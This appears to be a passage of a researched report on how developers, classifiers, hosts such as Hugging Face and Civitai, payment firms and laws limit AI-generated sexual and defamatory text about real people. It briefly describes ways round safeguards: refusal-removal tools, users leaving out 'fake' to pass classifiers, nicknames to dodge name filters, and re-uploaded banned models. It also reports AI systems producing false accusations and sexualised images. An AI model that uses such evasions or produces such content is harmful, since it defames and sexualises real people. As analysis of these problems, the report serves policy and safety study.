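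Filtering the training data seems to work better, at least for pictures. Stability AI trained its first Stable Diffusion image models on web data that included pornography. It filtered out adult material for version 2.0 in November 2022. After users complained, it apparently included that material again in a later version, SDXL. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult models derived from the first version, 186 from the second and 19,015 from SDXL.

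This exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people made far fewer models of any kind from version 2. A fairer measure is the ratio of adult to ordinary models, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20 and then rose to 0.69. Other changes between the versions may explain part of that, though users did complain that the filtered version was bad at sexual content and at celebrities. A developer's assurance that it filtered its data isn't enough either. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its Wan 2.1 video model, yet the Wan family became the most popular of the ten families for sexual video on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details and got one brief reply.

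A developer of text models would have trouble copying Stability AI's removal of explicit material from training data. Leaving out explicit prose might make a model worse at writing explicit stories until someone trained it further. But a model only needs to imitate news writing to produce the fake report that Marta Quell, the invented weather presenter, took a bribe, and developers are unlikely to remove news from their training data.

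### What a classifier can recognise

A service can use a classifier, a separate model that assigns prompts and answers to categories, to decide what to block. Meta's Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier from 2024, has a category for defamation, which Meta defines as text that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

Suppose a service runs the hotel story about Quell through such a classifier. The classifier can detect a named person and a sexual theme, but it can't determine from the story whether Quell exists. The service could check names against a list of celebrities, but the list would miss most private people. If the service blocked every sexual scene with a named character, it would block most romance novels.

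The bribe report is harder to classify because a true report about a presenter who did take money would contain the same sort of sentences. The classifier would need evidence from outside the text. Searching news archives would help only sometimes, because some true accusations have never appeared in the press. Meta acknowledges in its documentation for Llama Guard 3 that judging defamation may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends a more complex system for sensitive uses.

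A classifier without the facts about a person can detect accusations against them but can't tell which are false. If a chatbot writes 1,000 accusations about named people and 50 are false, blocking all 1,000 would also suppress 950 accurate answers, including reports of real convictions.

Classifiers on hosted services should catch deliberate lies more easily than hallucinations, because the user's request can reveal that the accusation is false. For example, someone who types "write a fake news report that Marta Quell took a bribe" has told the service that the story is untrue. This advantage may not last once users learn to leave out the word "fake". People who run an unrestricted model at home don't have to use a classifier.

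### Blocking a name

OpenAI used a name filter to stop ChatGPT from writing about the Australian mayor Brian Hood, whether or not the text was true. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database describes a hard-coded filter that interrupts the answer before the user receives it. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors*, typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "David Mayer" backwards also ended it.

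Willison (2024) lists six blocked names and notes that many belong to people who had complained about false statements from ChatGPT. The filter affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Companies that used its models through the programming interface could still get answers about Hood, so the filter did not correct the model or protect him from other chatbots built on it.

Journalists disagreed about why OpenAI had blocked these names. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, traced the filter to April 2023 and a settlement with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed this as speculation, and Edwards defended his reporting in the comments. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake.

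The block also drew attention to the name, and five threads about it appeared on a Reddit conspiracy forum. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and a law student could not have asked it about the work of Jonathan Zittrain, one of the two blocked professors.

These drawbacks may be acceptable when a name filter protects a private woman whom someone is tormenting on a companion site, since few other users have a reason to type her name. But she would have to know about the text first, and a determined user could switch to a nickname. If the user runs an unrestricted model at home, only that user could add such a filter.

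### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's rules would cover the hotel story if someone uploaded the story itself. Its content policy, which 404 Media quotes, bans "defamatory" content and sexual content "created without explicit consent". The policy also forbids publishing someone's private address without permission, according to the excerpt in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* extends consent to how people's identities are represented.

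A general unrestricted model contains no story about Quell, and Hugging Face doesn't seem to treat missing safeguards as a violation. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In October it removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber", but left up another altered copy from the same account and didn't explain why. If the marketing made the difference, Hugging Face would probably remove a model advertised for sexual stories about colleagues but keep the same file under a neutral name.

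GitHub, a site for programmers, openly uses such a test. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy says moderators may consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says and which sites it links to. This is a sensible way to judge a text model, because its weights rarely show what its maker intended, but the test is easier to pass for people who say little about what they upload.

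Hugging Face has changed its rules under pressure from Australia, but only for other kinds of material. The national regulator, eSafety, warned the company that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. Before uploading anything, users must now take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate such material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' August 2026 copy of the terms. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

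The new duty does not cover sexual or defamatory text about adults, but it could still affect some text models because Australian law's definition of child abuse material includes written descriptions. It is hard to see what "appropriate steps" someone who has removed a model's refusals could take to meet the duty.

### How well Hugging Face enforces its rules

Most of the evidence about enforcement concerns images. In 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models made to generate pornographic pictures of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of the models reported to it. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools on the site for making fake nudes of members of Congress and a senior judge. The company has also treated politicians inconsistently,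 removing models that imitated Xi Jinping's voice while similar ones of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, tools that people can use in a browser without downloading a model. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did. In a wider audit of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked prompts.

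The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about six in ten requests overall. This proportion can't be applied to text models, because people who want to edit a photograph may differ a lot from people who want a story.

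Hugging Face reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company what the technical obstacles were, how many tools it had removed and how a victim could report one. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face and promised to keep it an open platform, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026).

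eSafety's *Hugging Face* page lists a link that anyone can use to report content. Quell could use it to report a page that names her or a Space that chats in her name. She would have little to report about a general text model, even if she knew that someone had used it to write the hotel story.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's ban is the largest known removal of AI models of real people. It covered image and video models, many of which imitated a single person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on Civitai. Together, they had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

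Civitai first stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned such content. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to private individuals as well as celebrities, and to innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

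Payment companies have this power because a site that can't take cards loses most of its income. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. Payment companies could also pressure a companion site that charges for persona bots, whatever model it uses, but not a hobbyist who gives away an altered text model for free. Their pressure is also indiscriminate. Tensor.Art's restrictions covered pornographic models that depicted nobody real, and Civitai removed harmless portraits too.

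### Did the removals work?

Some of the banned models soon reappeared. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and hundreds of people on the chat service Discord organised an archive. They moved over 5,000 models to Hugging Face with a batch-upload program. The copies had uninformative names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Users had to look up a model's old Civitai name or link on a separate website, which linked to the copy. Kamachee and colleagues report that some copies stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

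Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media found roughly a tenth of them on Hugging Face. More may have survived on other sites or on people's own computers. The ban clearly made the models harder to find, because someone who used to type a name into Civitai now had to know that the Hugging Face archive existed. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result, so the ban's effect on victims is unknown.

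Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles matter even though determined users can get round them. They compare deepfakes to pirated films and music, and cite research that found removing pirate links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so some will presumably give up. Hobbyists also build their tools and guides around whichever models they can get first, so early choices influence later ones.

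This argument is good for images but weaker for text. If a host deletes the only image model of a regional weather presenter, the next user has to find photographs and train another, or use a general editing tool. Deleting one unrestricted text model leaves thousands of others that can write about her just as well. A host would have to remove most of them, and keep removing new copies, before a casual user noticed much difference.

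### Bots that pose as real people

Role-play services often forbid impersonation but don't check whom users' bots depict. Character.AI bans impersonating people, yet bots of K-pop singers and YouTubers are among its most popular. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported that Drew Crecente had found a Character.AI bot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Users had chatted with it at least 69 times. The company deleted the bot for violating its impersonation rule after Crecente's brother complained publicly.

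Crecente found the bot only because he had set up an alert for his daughter's name. A person is less likely to discover a bot that impersonates her if her name is more common or the bot uses only her first name, and she will probably never discover one that its creator has made private.

Meta had a looser rule in 2025, which banned direct impersonation of public figures on its hosted chatbot service but allowed celebrity bots labelled as parody. In August 2025, Reuters reported that flirtatious bots of Taylor Swift and other stars had appeared on Meta's apps, some without the label, and that a Meta employee had made some of them. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story ran. A parody label makes sense for a joke about a singer, but it wouldn't have helped the professor James Florence stalked, because his bots gave strangers her address.

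CrushOn.ai's rule against images of real people did not cover written personas like the ones Florence made. Aishwarya Rai Bachchan apparently had to get a court order against JanitorAI, the other service Florence used, and few private people can afford to do that.

These services could check bots for contact details without knowing whether the bots' claims are true. Software can easily recognise a street address or phone number next to a full name, and few fictional characters need a real one. A service could hold such a bot for review before strangers can talk to it. This would have been an obstacle for Florence, and it would work equally well on a service running an unrestricted open model. It would not help if a user copied the persona to a private computer, but there the bot could not invite strangers.

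### Posts, search results and notices

A website can remove generated text as easily as any other text, but its legal reasons for doing so vary by country. In the United States, Section 230 generally lets a forum ignore a defamation complaint. Even winning in court may not get the text removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the Supreme Court of California held that Yelp did not have to delete reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. Three of the four justices in the majority thought Section 230 barred the removal order, while the fourth ruled for Yelp because it had not been a party to the case.

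English law gives websites a stronger incentive to act on complaints. Under regulations in force since 2014, a site can keep a defence against a defamation claim by passing the complaint to the person who posted the text, usually within 48 hours. If the poster doesn't answer within about five days, the site has to take the post down to keep the defence. If the poster replies with a name and address and refuses to have the post removed, it can stay up. The complainant can then sue the poster, but may need a court order to learn who that is.

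This procedure would work fairly well for Owen Tarrick, the invented teacher. Someone who had a model invent a theft has little reason to identify himself, so the site would probably remove the post. But an anonymous parent who posted a true account of a theft might also stay silent, and the site would remove that post too.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content. A host can lose its protection from liability after a precise notice if the content is clearly illegal without detailed legal analysis. A post giving the professor's address and inviting people to assault her would meet that standard, but the claim that Tarrick took $9,000 would not, unless he could send proof that it was false.

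Search engines can make a post harder to find without removing it from the website. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that Google must remove a page from searches for a person's name if that person provides evidence that a substantial part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need to win a case against the website first. A letter from Tarrick's school might be enough, although someone who searched for the school and the class trip could still find the page. In the United States, Google will consider removing results that expose a home address or phone number, but it generally expects a court order for defamation.

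Fiction sites have mostly dealt with AI text in other ways. AO3 allows labelled stories about real people, including those written with AI. People once sold violent stories about Anita Sarkeesian in Amazon's Kindle store. Since 2023, Amazon has required authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text and has limited them to three new self-published titles a day. The limit slows bulk publishing but doesn't stop someone from publishing a single story about a real woman.

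Under any of these procedures, the subject has to complain again about each reworded version that someone posts.

### Should hosts remove unrestricted models?

The main argument for removing these models is that most people won't make their own. A teenager who wants a cruel story about a classmate might lose interest if the first few searches found nothing. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards, but sees this as different from distributing altered models to everyone. eSafety compares model hosts to app stores, which already decide what the public can easily install.

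People who make altered models reply that most uses are legitimate. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". A novelist may need a violent or sexual scene that a hosted chatbot won't write, and researchers study altered models to learn how safeguards fail. Privacy is also a good reason, since someone writing about their own abuse may not want a company to read it. The founder of the companion site Seewa AI, for example, could open every conversation his users had.

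Kamachee and colleagues take the harm from open models more seriously than Weidmann does, but they don't want to ban the models. They accept that open models spread power more widely and support safety research, and they ask developers and hosts to make abuse harder. They also point out that keeping a model closed protects nobody if its operator is careless. Grok, which runs on a company's servers, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in January 2026.

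Removing unrestricted models would probably do very little to reduce defamation, because a model with its safeguards intact may also write a false news report. It might do somewhat more to reduce sexual stories about real people, since ordinary models refuse these requests more often. But a host that removed the models would also take them away from everyone who uses them for fiction about invented people. Sexual and defamatory text alone doesn't seem to justify removing them all, though other dangers, such as cyberattacks, might.

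Hosts have a much better case for removing anything that targets a particular person. For example, someone could train a text model on a former girlfriend's messages so that it writes like her, and upload it under her name. A moderator can identify the victim, and removing the model would have almost no effect on other users. Hugging Face's existing rules on consent and privacy arguably cover it, but the company would have to act on her complaint before other people downloaded copies.

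A host could also make general unrestricted models slightly harder to get. One altered GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face is available only to users who accept conditions. If the site required this for every such model, along with an account and a confirmed age, some teenagers would give up. The site would also have a list of who had downloaded the models. That might help the police after a case like Florence's, but it would worry people who chose an open model for its privacy.
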